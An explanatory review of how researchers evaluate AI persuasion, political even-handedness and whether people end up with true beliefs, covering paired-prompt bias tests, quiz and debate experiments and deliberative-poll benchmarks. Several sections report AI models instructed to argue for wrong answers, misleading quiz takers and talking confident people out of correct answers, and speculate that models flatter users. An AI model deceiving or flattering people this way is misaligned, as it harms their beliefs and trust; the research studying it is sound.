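AI companies mostly test for political bias with paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the side they favour. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. The prompts include requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and summaries of evidence. A language model grades each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low grade.

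Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader also recorded how often replies acknowledged opposing views, and the highest score was only 46%, for Opus 4.1. A model can score high on the first measure and low on the second by writing two equally good essays that each ignore the other side. A high score for even-handedness is therefore weak evidence that a user who makes only one of the two requests will read about opposing views.

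The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it graded its own replies along with its competitors'. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement in a similar test with human graders, though two models can agree and both be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4's replies. Claude's stricter grading of such pairs seems right, since one user got an essay and the other didn't.

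Some requests in the test ask what research supports a position. If the research mostly supports one side, a model would score well on this test by creating false balance, making both replies look equally well supported. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using pairs about values or by supplying invented evidence of equal strength for each side. Paired prompts also can't reveal a third view that both replies leave out.

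Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests as proprietary and opaque, limited to American liberals and conservatives, and lacking human evaluations. The first criticism is too harsh on Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. The other two are mostly fair, and Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on American politics and graded only single replies. OpenAI said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had shown less political bias in its own tests than any of its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Anthropic still tests for political even-handedness before release, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on it.

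### Descriptions that a view's holders would accept

A chatbot can include every view and still describe some of them in terms only their opponents would use. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's position in a way that side would recognise and support. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in 2011 for people who claim to understand their opponents.

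To run this test on a chatbot, an evaluator could collect short statements from people who hold a view and have the model write others. Different holders of the view would then read a mixture of the two and say whether they would accept each statement as their own. Suppose supporters of free buses accept 80% of the human statements and 78% of the model's, while opponents accept 80% of the human statements and only 55% of the model's. The model presents the opponents' view much less well than the supporters'. The evaluator needs the human statements for comparison because one side might be more divided or harder to please, and so accept fewer statements from any writer.

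The approval study comes close to this test. Participants on the conservative side gave an approval score of 0.74 to the answers that argued for their position, and those on the liberal side gave 0.75 to the answers that argued for theirs, so GPT-5.4 seems to have argued both cases about equally well. However, participants may have approved of an answer that defended their position with arguments they would never use.

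Acceptance also doesn't show that an argument is strong. Most people who hold a view might accept a crude version of it, or a flattering one that skips its difficulties. A stricter test would include people who have defended the view in public and know the best objections to it.

### Answers without an instruction to persuade

The tests above measure what an answer contains, but not whether a slightly one-sided answer changes anyone's mind. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Their 1,912 American participants read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which was instructed to write as a historian and teacher or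 to frame the events from a liberal or a conservative perspective. The AI summaries were factually accurate, so a fact-check would not have distinguished between them.

Participants then rated their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
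| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked GPT-4o to take a side. The effect is small, equivalent to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. It is also less certain than the average suggests, because when the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no clear effect of the default summaries in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was none. The deliberately liberal summaries did affect all three groups.

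Karell thinks the events' obscurity probably mattered. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, he told PsyPost that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because most people already have firm opinions about them. If he is right, default answers would have the most influence on subjects where readers are least able to notice omissions.

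The experiment also can't show which summary was one-sided. Wikipedia was the baseline, but its articles have their own emphasis, and the result would be the same if GPT-4o's summary were fair and Wikipedia's leaned slightly to the right. To find out, evaluators could ask people who sympathise with the strikers and people who sympathise with the employers to rate how well each summary represents their side, before other participants read the summaries and give their opinions.

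## Testing whether people end up with true beliefs

When a question has a correct answer, an evaluator can also measure true-belief formation, the extent to which an exchange makes people's beliefs more accurate. This doesn't depend on how the persuader behaved. If a chatbot uses flattery to convince someone, correctly, that a vaccine is safe, that person's belief has become more accurate. Someone who hears a fair summary of misleading early studies may end up with a less accurate belief.

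The simplest measure is the change in accuracy, meaning how many more questions people answer correctly with the persuader than without it. But accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so it stays the same when someone goes from weakly believing a falsehood to being certain of it.

### The Brier score

The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the squared gap between the probability someone gives to a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

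Suppose a chatbot raises someone's confidence in a claim from 60% to 90%:

| The claim is | Score at 60% | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| False | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

The person moved 30 points whether the claim is true or false, but the score improves by 0.15 if it is true and worsens by 0.45 if it is false. A chatbot that caused the same shift on many claims would improve the average score only if more than three-quarters of them were true. If half were true, the average would worsen from 0.26 to 0.41.

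The score only makes sense if people's answers are probabilities. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns that answers on a slider from "guessing" to "certain" don't become probabilities when divided by 100. For example, Jones and colleagues treated 0% confidence as complete uncertainty between two answers, which is a 50% chance of being right. Trattner recommends asking people directly for the probability that their answer is correct and explaining what the numbers mean.

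### Accepting more of everything

A chatbot can also make people more accurate on some claims just by making them more trusting or more suspicious. Discernment is the difference between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones. In this invented example, people rate ten true and ten false claims from 0 to 100:

| | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
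| Before any conversation | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After a chatbot that endorses everything | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| After a chatbot that doubts everything | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| After a chatbot that weighs the evidence | 75 | 25 | 50 |

An evaluator who tested only true claims would give a chatbot that endorses everything the same score as one that weighs the evidence. A chatbot that doubts everything would score just as well if the evaluator tested only false claims. This matters for debunking experiments because most of the theories they test are false, so a general increase in suspicion would look like progress.

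The truth advantage is how much more a persuader moves people when arguing for true claims than for false ones. It describes the persuader, whereas discernment describes what listeners believe. GPT-4o had no consistent truth advantage in the conspiracy experiments, but most participants were unsure what to believe, which matters for interpreting that result.

### A quiz with truthful and deceptive persuaders

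In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy with a ten-question quiz. The 888 quiz takers chose between two answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone, while others exchanged messages with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

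People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The table shows the accuracy of the others, with the difference from 70.2% in brackets.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |

Claude was better than the paid humans at both helping and misleading people. If Claude argued for the right answer half the time, people's average accuracy would be 68.8%, slightly lower than when they work alone. It would have to argue for the right answer about 55% of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy.

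In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% with a truthful model and 57.8% with a deceptive one.

These results don't settle whether Claude had a truth advantage. It lowered accuracy slightly more when deceptive than it raised it when truthful, but people working alone were wrong on only 29.8% of the questions, so a truthful persuader had much less room to change the result. Claude achieved 41% of the largest possible gain and 22% of the largest possible loss. By this measure, Claude did better when truthful, but the comparison isn't quite fair because some people who were right knew the answer and would have been hard to mislead. A better test would compare people who are equally confident, some right and others wrong.

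People became somewhat warier of Claude during the quiz. The rate at which they followed its wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but the rate for its right advice showed no clear decline. Those who had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it also followed Claude less often afterwards. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that people learn to discount an AI once they have caught it being wrong.

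### Learning which adviser to trust

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of learning more directly in four experiments. People learned which AI to trust only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. On the first four, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

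The table shows how often participants switched to an AI adviser's answer on the fifth question:

| Fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| The right answer they were surest of (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
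| The right answer they were surest of (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| One they were confident about, rightly or wrongly (Experiment 4) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Even with feedback, most people in Experiment 1 followed an adviser that had always been wrong, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw errors.

Experiment 1 also shows that a large persuasion effect can occur without improving accuracy. Average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, but accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

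These results seem to conflict with the quiz, where people grew warier of Claude's wrong answers. The difference may be because quiz takers earned money for correct answers and Jones and colleagues' participants did not. Those participants resisted some false claims in the early conversations, but without feedback, this didn't lower their later trust in the adviser.

### When the truth has an advantage

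To measure the truth advantage, Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant and its track record could not explain the result. The AI persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 71%. Nearly all of this gap came from confident people:

| Participant's confidence | Persuaded of the truth | Persuaded of a falsehood | Truth advantage |
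|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

In estimates from a statistical model, confident people who were right resisted false arguments much more than unsure people who were right, while confident people who were wrong were still fairly easy to correct. This could be because the confident people who were right knew something that helped them spot problems with the arguments.

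That is encouraging, but people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues also point out that people usually ask AI about things they are unsure of, and the truth had almost no advantage when people were unsure.

True answers seem to have been more persuasive than false ones because of the conversations, not because they looked more plausible. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a statement of the supposedly correct answer. In the early questions without feedback, conversations persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time, while statements alone did so 25% of the time for true answers and 32% for false ones.

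A truth advantage can also appear because a model refuses to keep lying. Across the four experiments, the AI gave up its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where it defended the truth. Without the conversations where it gave up, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence became stronger. Evaluators should report results with and without these conversations, because a model that users can train or instruct not to give up would lose this part of the advantage.

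### Debates between models

People may spot a false answer more easily if someone argues against it. In an AI debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. It relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Early tests of debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, debates worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that in this setup, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive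 made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden from the judge, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

Khan and colleagues' study also suggests why the opponent matters. According to Jones and colleagues, when people had a single adviser, the truth advantage was weaker if that adviser was a better debater. Greater persuasiveness can therefore help people find the truth if both sides improve, but can hinder them if only one side improves.

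Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who talked with a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

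The benefit is probably smaller than the 16-point gain, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The groups ended only about 9 points apart, and 57.6% accuracy is still not very high.

The 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. The accuracy of people with mainstream beliefs rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a conversation with a single adviser.

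AI judges are a poor substitute for people in these tests. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using either model to predict how debates affect people would mislead an evaluator.

### Truth or the model's own view

When a model argues for a true answer, it is usually also arguing for the answer it would give without an assigned side. It may therefore seem more persuasive when arguing for the truth only because it is more persuasive when arguing for its own answer. If so, the truth advantage would disappear on questions the model gets wrong.

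Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied this using 145 moral and other contested questions. They asked four models for their views several times, kept the questions the models answered consistently, and had the models argue both sides. The models won more often when defending their own view, even though a different AI judge preferred their arguments for the opposite view.

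This doesn't show that sincerity is persuasive, because the judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which may have shared the debaters' views. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. The questions also had no agreed answer, so the study could not measure whether anyone moved towards the truth.

Human persuaders provide some evidence that truth itself makes an answer easier to argue for. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people arguing for a true answer succeeded 57% of the time if they had originally got the question wrong and 55% if they had got it right. Persuaders were least successful when defending falsehoods they had recognised as false. Evaluators could run a similar test on AI by collecting questions that a model consistently gets wrong and having it argue both sides. If the model were more persuasive when arguing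 for its own wrong answers than for the correct ones, it would be only weakly reassuring that it was more persuasive when arguing for the truth on other questions.

### Understanding and deference

People can reach a correct answer by trusting an adviser without understanding why it is correct. In one question, Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. Suppose two people guess day 5, and a chatbot persuades both that the answer is day 9. One realizes that the starter must have doubled between day 9 and day 10, while the other just trusts the chatbot. Their accuracy and Brier scores improve equally, even though only the first person understands the answer.

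Deferring is often sensible, since nobody can check everything a doctor or an encyclopedia tells them. But people who defer will probably accept the adviser's mistakes too, and may do no better on their own. An evaluator can use several follow-up questions to tell the two apart:

| Test | Question | Understanding | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question | When was the starter a quarter of its day-10 size? | Day 8 | A guess |
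| Own words | Why isn't the answer day 5? | It doubled again on the last day | The AI said it was day 9 |
| Bad counterargument | Isn't half of ten five? | Stays with day 9 | May go back to day 5 |

The main test is whether people can answer new questions without the adviser. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing the items with GPT-4o raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The AI always argued for the correct answer, and people who were initially wrong switched to it in 81% of conversations.

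After each session, participants judged new items alone. In week 4 their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower than in week 0, and the decline was almost entirely on fake items. When they judged items alone before talking with the AI, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week 4, and that drop could be due to chance. The results give no sign that people learned to recognise fake news. But the study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that the AI made them worse at it. Tiredness or boredom might explain part of the decline.

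After a debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different part of the topic. These people answered correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before the debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the benefit carried over, because accuracy was nearly the same as when people answered the question that was debated. But the uncertainty in that comparison was about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carried over.

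Studies of teaching suggest that the form of help affects how much people learn. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found that interactive tutoring by the AI LearnLM prepared struggling students for the next unit better than fixed hints did. Trattner describes a mathematics experiment in which students with unrestricted AI help did better during practice but worse afterwards than students who had practised without it. A tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's results in a game, but they had no clear advantage when they later played alone.

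Trattner proposes a fuller test for AI fact-checking. Researchers would randomly assign people to practise with an AI, practise without one or do something unrelated, and test everyone on new claims a week or two later without AI. Suppose both practice groups judge 70% of the claims correctly and the third group judges 60% correctly. The AI users learned something, since they did better than people who hadn't practised, but they learned no more than people who practised without AI. A study with only one of these comparison groups would show only one of these two findings.

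New questions may also be too easy if they closely resemble the old ones, because people can answer from memory, or too hard if they need unrelated knowledge, even for someone who understood the explanation. Trattner suggests including questions with several degrees of similarity to the old ones. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives an example of a rule that should carry over to any topic, which is to check whether the people in a study are the people the claim is about. It also counts withholding judgement as correct when the evidence is too weak to decide.

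*Agentivism* (2026), a theory of learning with AI, recommends asking people to explain an answer after a delay. They should do this without the transcript, and the graders shouldn't know which adviser each person had. Someone may still repeat a sentence they remember without understanding it, so it helps to change a detail and ask whether the explanation still works. For example, a person who only remembers that the starter "doubled on the last day" may not be able to say what would change if it tripled every day.

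In 42% of the conversations in Experiment 3, an AI used a bad counterargument to talk someone out of a right answer they were highly confident about. The experiment tested beliefs that people already held, so an evaluator would need to repeat it with beliefs that people had just acquired from an AI.

The test also needs good counterarguments, because someone who rejects every objection may just be stubborn. If 30% of people change their minds after a bad counterargument and 80% do after a good one, they are paying attention to the quality of the argument. If the figures were 30% and 35%, they would mostly be ignoring it.

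### Who decides what is true

All these measures need a list of correct answers, which is easy to write for the sourdough question but harder for claims about health or history. Trattner recommends that researchers record the evidence for each answer and any disagreements between the people who checked it.

Conspiracy theories are a difficult case because not all of them are clearly false. In the debunking experiments reported in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used an AI model with web search to judge the theories that participants named. The model assessed each theory's main conspiratorial claim, not the background facts, and could also label a theory partly true, plausible or too vague to check. It rated about 70% of the 1,290 theories in the first study false or mostly false. For the other theories, an evaluator can't assume that a fall in belief made people more accurate.

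Mistakes in the answer key make a truth advantage look smaller than it is. If a persuader's real advantage is 17 points, but 10% of the claims marked true are false and 10% of those marked false are true, the measured advantage would be 80% of the real one, or 13.6 points.

An AI used to write the list may share the persuader's errors. If both wrongly say that a medicine works, the evaluation will count people who come to believe this as having moved towards the truth. Human experts with access to the evidence should therefore check at least a sample of the answers, including some on which different models disagree.

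Forecasting questions avoid some of these problems. An evaluator can ask whether something will happen by a certain date, have an AI argue for a randomly chosen side, and score people's answers once the result is known. Neither the AI nor the question writers can know the answer beforehand. Liu and colleagues included forecasting questions in their quiz alongside trivia and optical illusions.

The result of a single forecast is weak evidence about whether someone was right to change their mind. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a chatbot moves someone's estimate from 50% to 70%. Their expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. But 30% of the time the event won't happen, and their score will worsen from 0.25 to 0.49 even though the chatbot gave them good advice. An evaluator therefore needs many questions about events that don't all depend on the same thing, because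 twenty questions about one election might all turn out the same way after a single surprise.

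## Judging changes of mind where there is no agreed answer

There is no agreed answer to whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month, but some changes of mind about it still seem better than others. Learning what the payments would cost and whom they would help seems a better reason to support them than hearing a chatbot call opponents heartless.

An evaluator could ask whether people changed their minds as they would have after hearing both sides, whether they keep the new opinion once they know what the persuader was doing, or whether they can give better reasons than before. Most contested questions also have factual parts, which an evaluator can score for accuracy.

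### Separating facts from values

Whether the payments are a good idea depends partly on predictions, such as how much less people would work. It also depends on value judgements, such as whether people who could work should get money without working.

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, so the payments would cost $120 billion a year, and reliable trials have found that people who receive them work 3% fewer hours. An evaluator might split the question like this:

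| Part of the question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What would the payments cost each year? | $120 billion |
| How much less would people work? | 3% |
| Should people who could work get money without working? | None |
| How much extra tax is a given fall in poverty worth? | None |

Before talking to a chatbot, one participant expects people to work 20% less and rates the payments at 30. The evaluator also asks how she would rate them if the figure were only 3%, and she says 50. After the chatbot argues for the payments, she expects people to work 3% less and rates the payments at 58.

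**Total change = 58 − 30 = 28 points**

**Change explained by the corrected fact = 50 − 30 = 20 points**

By her own standards, the corrected fact justifies 20 of the 28 points. The other 8 could come from a good moral argument, another fact or flattery. If she had moved to 58 while still expecting a 20% fall, the correction would explain none of the change.

People may be bad at predicting how a fact would affect their opinion. An evaluator can check this by telling another randomly chosen group only the 3% figure and measuring how much their opinions change.

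The list should include facts that help each side. If the participant also thinks the payments would cost just $40 billion, correcting her would not help a chatbot argue for them. The list should avoid words like "affordable", which mix a cost with a judgement about whether it is worth paying. Some apparent value judgements rest on predictions. A person who says nobody should get money for nothing may believe that most recipients would stop working, and might think differently if she expected them to keep working.

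### Agreement with considered opinion

A considered opinion is one that a person reaches after hearing balanced information and the other side's arguments. Deliberative polls try to measure it for a whole population. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes their aim as a picture of what the entire public would think under good conditions. James Fishkin, a political scientist, came up with the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have since used it more than 150 times. It usually works like this:

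1. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of the public.
2. They send these people balanced briefing materials and invite them to meet for a weekend.
3. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and prepare questions.
4. They put the questions to experts and politicians who disagree with each other.
5. They answer the original survey again.

Opinions can change a lot. In a 2010 British poll, support for lowering the voting age to 16 rose from 40% to 51%. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%.

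*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using the opinion shifts seen in deliberative polls as a benchmark for AI. If talking with a model moves people in the same directions as a deliberative poll, that is some reassurance about the model's influence. People who disagree about which direction is right can still accept this standard if they think the poll was fair.

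*DeliberationBench* uses results from four American polls on 65 proposals, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. Of the proposals, 29 concerned American politics, including the $1,000 payments, and 36 concerned how chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans to rate some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of these new participants discussed the topic of their proposals, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. Their only instruction in the policy discussions was not to reveal their name or maker.

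Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. If there were no link, an association this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and 1% of the time for the ones about chatbots (p = 0.01). These p-values don't measure how close the match was. Conversations about travel produced no clear association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the match seems to come from discussing the issue. However, the 65 proposals cover only 12 topics, and opinions on related proposals probably move together, so they are weaker evidence than 65 separate issues would be.

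The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls on American politics, but was practically unchanged (+0.03) after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

Another possibility is that people move closer together because they talk to each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 391 three-person groups. The most extreme opinions in a group converged during discussion, even when members had prepared only by watching an unrelated video. A chatbot that talks with one person at a time can't have this effect, however fair it is.

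In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call it encouraging that the six models had similar effects on opinion. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed real differences.

An evaluator could apply the benchmark to a model that argues for an assigned side by having it argue both for and against each proposal. If the model moves people 9 points when its side matches the direction of the poll and 8 points when it doesn't, it is almost as good at moving people away from considered opinion as towards it.

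### Why a match with a poll is not enough

A model can move people in the same direction as a poll for bad reasons, such as a study it invented. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also testing whether a model gives people true beliefs and represents different views fairly.

They also assume that opinions in the polls themselves change mainly because of information, reflection and discussion. Transcripts could help test this, but *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that coding them by hand costs so much that few researchers have analysed them systematically.

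A 2007 Bulgarian poll shows why the assumption matters. Agreement that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, but agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60% to 69%. Participants may have learned about poor living conditions, or some may have picked up each other's prejudices. A chatbot that raised agreement with the second statement would match the poll's result whichever explanation is right.

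The result also depends on the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts can't choose the contents from a neutral standpoint. The materials may matter more than the discussion, since Li and colleagues cite research on citizen juries in which attitudes shifted more while people gathered information and reflected alone than during formal discussion. Organisers could test the effect of the materials by having two politically different teams write separate briefings and giving each to a random half of the sample. If the halves moved in opposite directions on a proposal, that proposal would make a poor benchmark.

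Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. They recommend investigating large disagreements individually, because a model could inform people better than the poll did. They would treat a zero or, especially, a negative correlation as a warning, but they don't want developers to train models towards a perfect match.

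Testing every new model on thousands of people would be expensive, so the team plans to screen models with simulated users first. But simulated users may not change their minds the way people do. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compares how people and simulated participants change their answers after the same balanced briefing. On questions about outgroups, people moderated their views, while GPT-5.1's simulated participants moved in the opposite direction.

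### Keeping an opinion after disclosure

People can also judge their own changes of mind. One test, endorsement after disclosure, is whether they keep a new opinion after learning the persuader's aim, its instructions and what it left out. If they drop the opinion, the persuasion probably depended on hiding these things.

Salvi and colleagues included a version of this test in their book-shopping experiment by letting participants reconsider keeping their book after learning which books the system had promoted. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after a persuasive chat, 3.2 points after a chat that only listed sponsored books first, and 1.2 points, which could be chance, after an ordinary search. Only about a third of participants had kept their book to begin with, so the 5-point drop is a net loss of roughly one in seven of them, though Salvi and colleagues call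 these drops modest.

This test of endorsement was incomplete because someone might prefer the book to a dollar but wish they had chosen a different book. The disclosure also focused on what the chatbot had promoted, although persuasion was most strongly associated with how it described the alternatives, which was flatly or with caveats. A fuller test would give people fair descriptions of the other books and let them choose again.

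The disclosure should come after the conversation, because disclosing earlier changes how people listen. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions beforehand, the persuasion effect halved, but participants also felt colder towards the chatbot and found the campaign's methods less acceptable, so some may have been reacting to the campaign more than to its arguments.

People might also drop a well-supported opinion because they are annoyed to learn that someone set out to persuade them. An evaluator can allow for this by including a persuader that presents the evidence fairly. Suppose this persuader and one that hides contrary evidence each move people 10 points, and disclosure reduces the effect to 8 points for the fair one and 3 for the other. Annoyance might explain about 2 points of the second persuader's 7-point loss, but probably not the other 5. The disclosure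 should not argue for the other side, because that would make it a second attempt at persuasion, like the corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments.

A harder problem is that people may endorse an opinion simply because they now hold it. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked Swedish voters to rate 12 political statements shortly before an election. For 113 voters, the researchers secretly changed some answers to favour the opposing coalition, then asked the voters to explain them. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of participants accepted an overall score that put them on the opposing side. Their voting intentions moved 15.9 points towards that score on a 100-point scale, while those of a group with unaltered answers hardly changed.

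*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions after a similar trick in Argentina. Participants were less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Evaluators should therefore ask how confident people are in a new opinion as well as whether they would keep it. The Swedish result is weaker evidence against endorsement after disclosure than it first appears, because participants accepted the false scores before they learned about the trick.

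A comparison group could show how much being persuaded first matters. The evaluator would give people who never talked with the persuader its arguments, the facts it left out and the disclosure, all at once. Suppose they rate the proposal at 52 on average, while people who talked with the persuader before receiving the same disclosure rate it at 60. Both groups now have the same information, so the 8-point difference comes from having talked with the persuader first.

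### Better reasons for both sides

A conversation can improve someone's understanding of a question whether or not they change their mind. Cappella, Price and Nir (2002), in *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, measured this kind of understanding by asking people to give reasons for their own opinion and reasons that someone with the opposite opinion might have. Each relevant reason earns a point, according to the reference entry *Argument repertoire*.

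Evaluators should report the two sides separately, as an invented example shows:

| | Own side | Other side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After a one-sided chatbot | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| After a balanced chatbot | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Both chatbots double the total, but only the balanced one helps people understand their opponents. *Does disagreement contribute to more deliberative opinion* analyses a 2000 survey of 1,684 Americans, in which people who encountered more disagreement could give more reasons, especially for opposing views. This fits the idea that hearing the other side helps people understand it, although people who already know its arguments may also be more willing to talk with opponents.

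Counting reasons doesn't show whether they are any good, or whether opponents would recognise them as their own. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) tested recognition with 1,200 people in the UK who disagreed about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Half wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. A writer passed if opponents agreed with the imitated reasons at least as much as with reasons from people who held that position. Understanding was high on all three topics, and those who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. An evaluator using this to test a chatbot would need less familiar issues, on which people have more room to improve.

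Reasons and opinions can change independently. In Li and colleagues' experiment, some participants spent seven minutes before their group discussion with an AI that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for a side. Others reflected alone in writing or watched an unrelated video. Over the study, opinions moved about equally far in all three conditions, by 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. But participants who had talked with the AI reported understanding the other side's reasons better than those in the other two conditions did. Their groups also had better discussions, with about 62% scoring above the median video group.

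An LLM judge graded the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. The same model had questioned the participants, so it may have graded the way of arguing it had encouraged more highly. The researchers did check its grades against another model and against people on a sample of 108 messages. The improvement in understanding is less certain because participants rated it themselves, and most of their advantage had faded by the end of the group discussion. Asking them to write down the other side's reasons before and after the AI conversation would have shown whether they understood those reasons better.

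## Combining the tests in one evaluation

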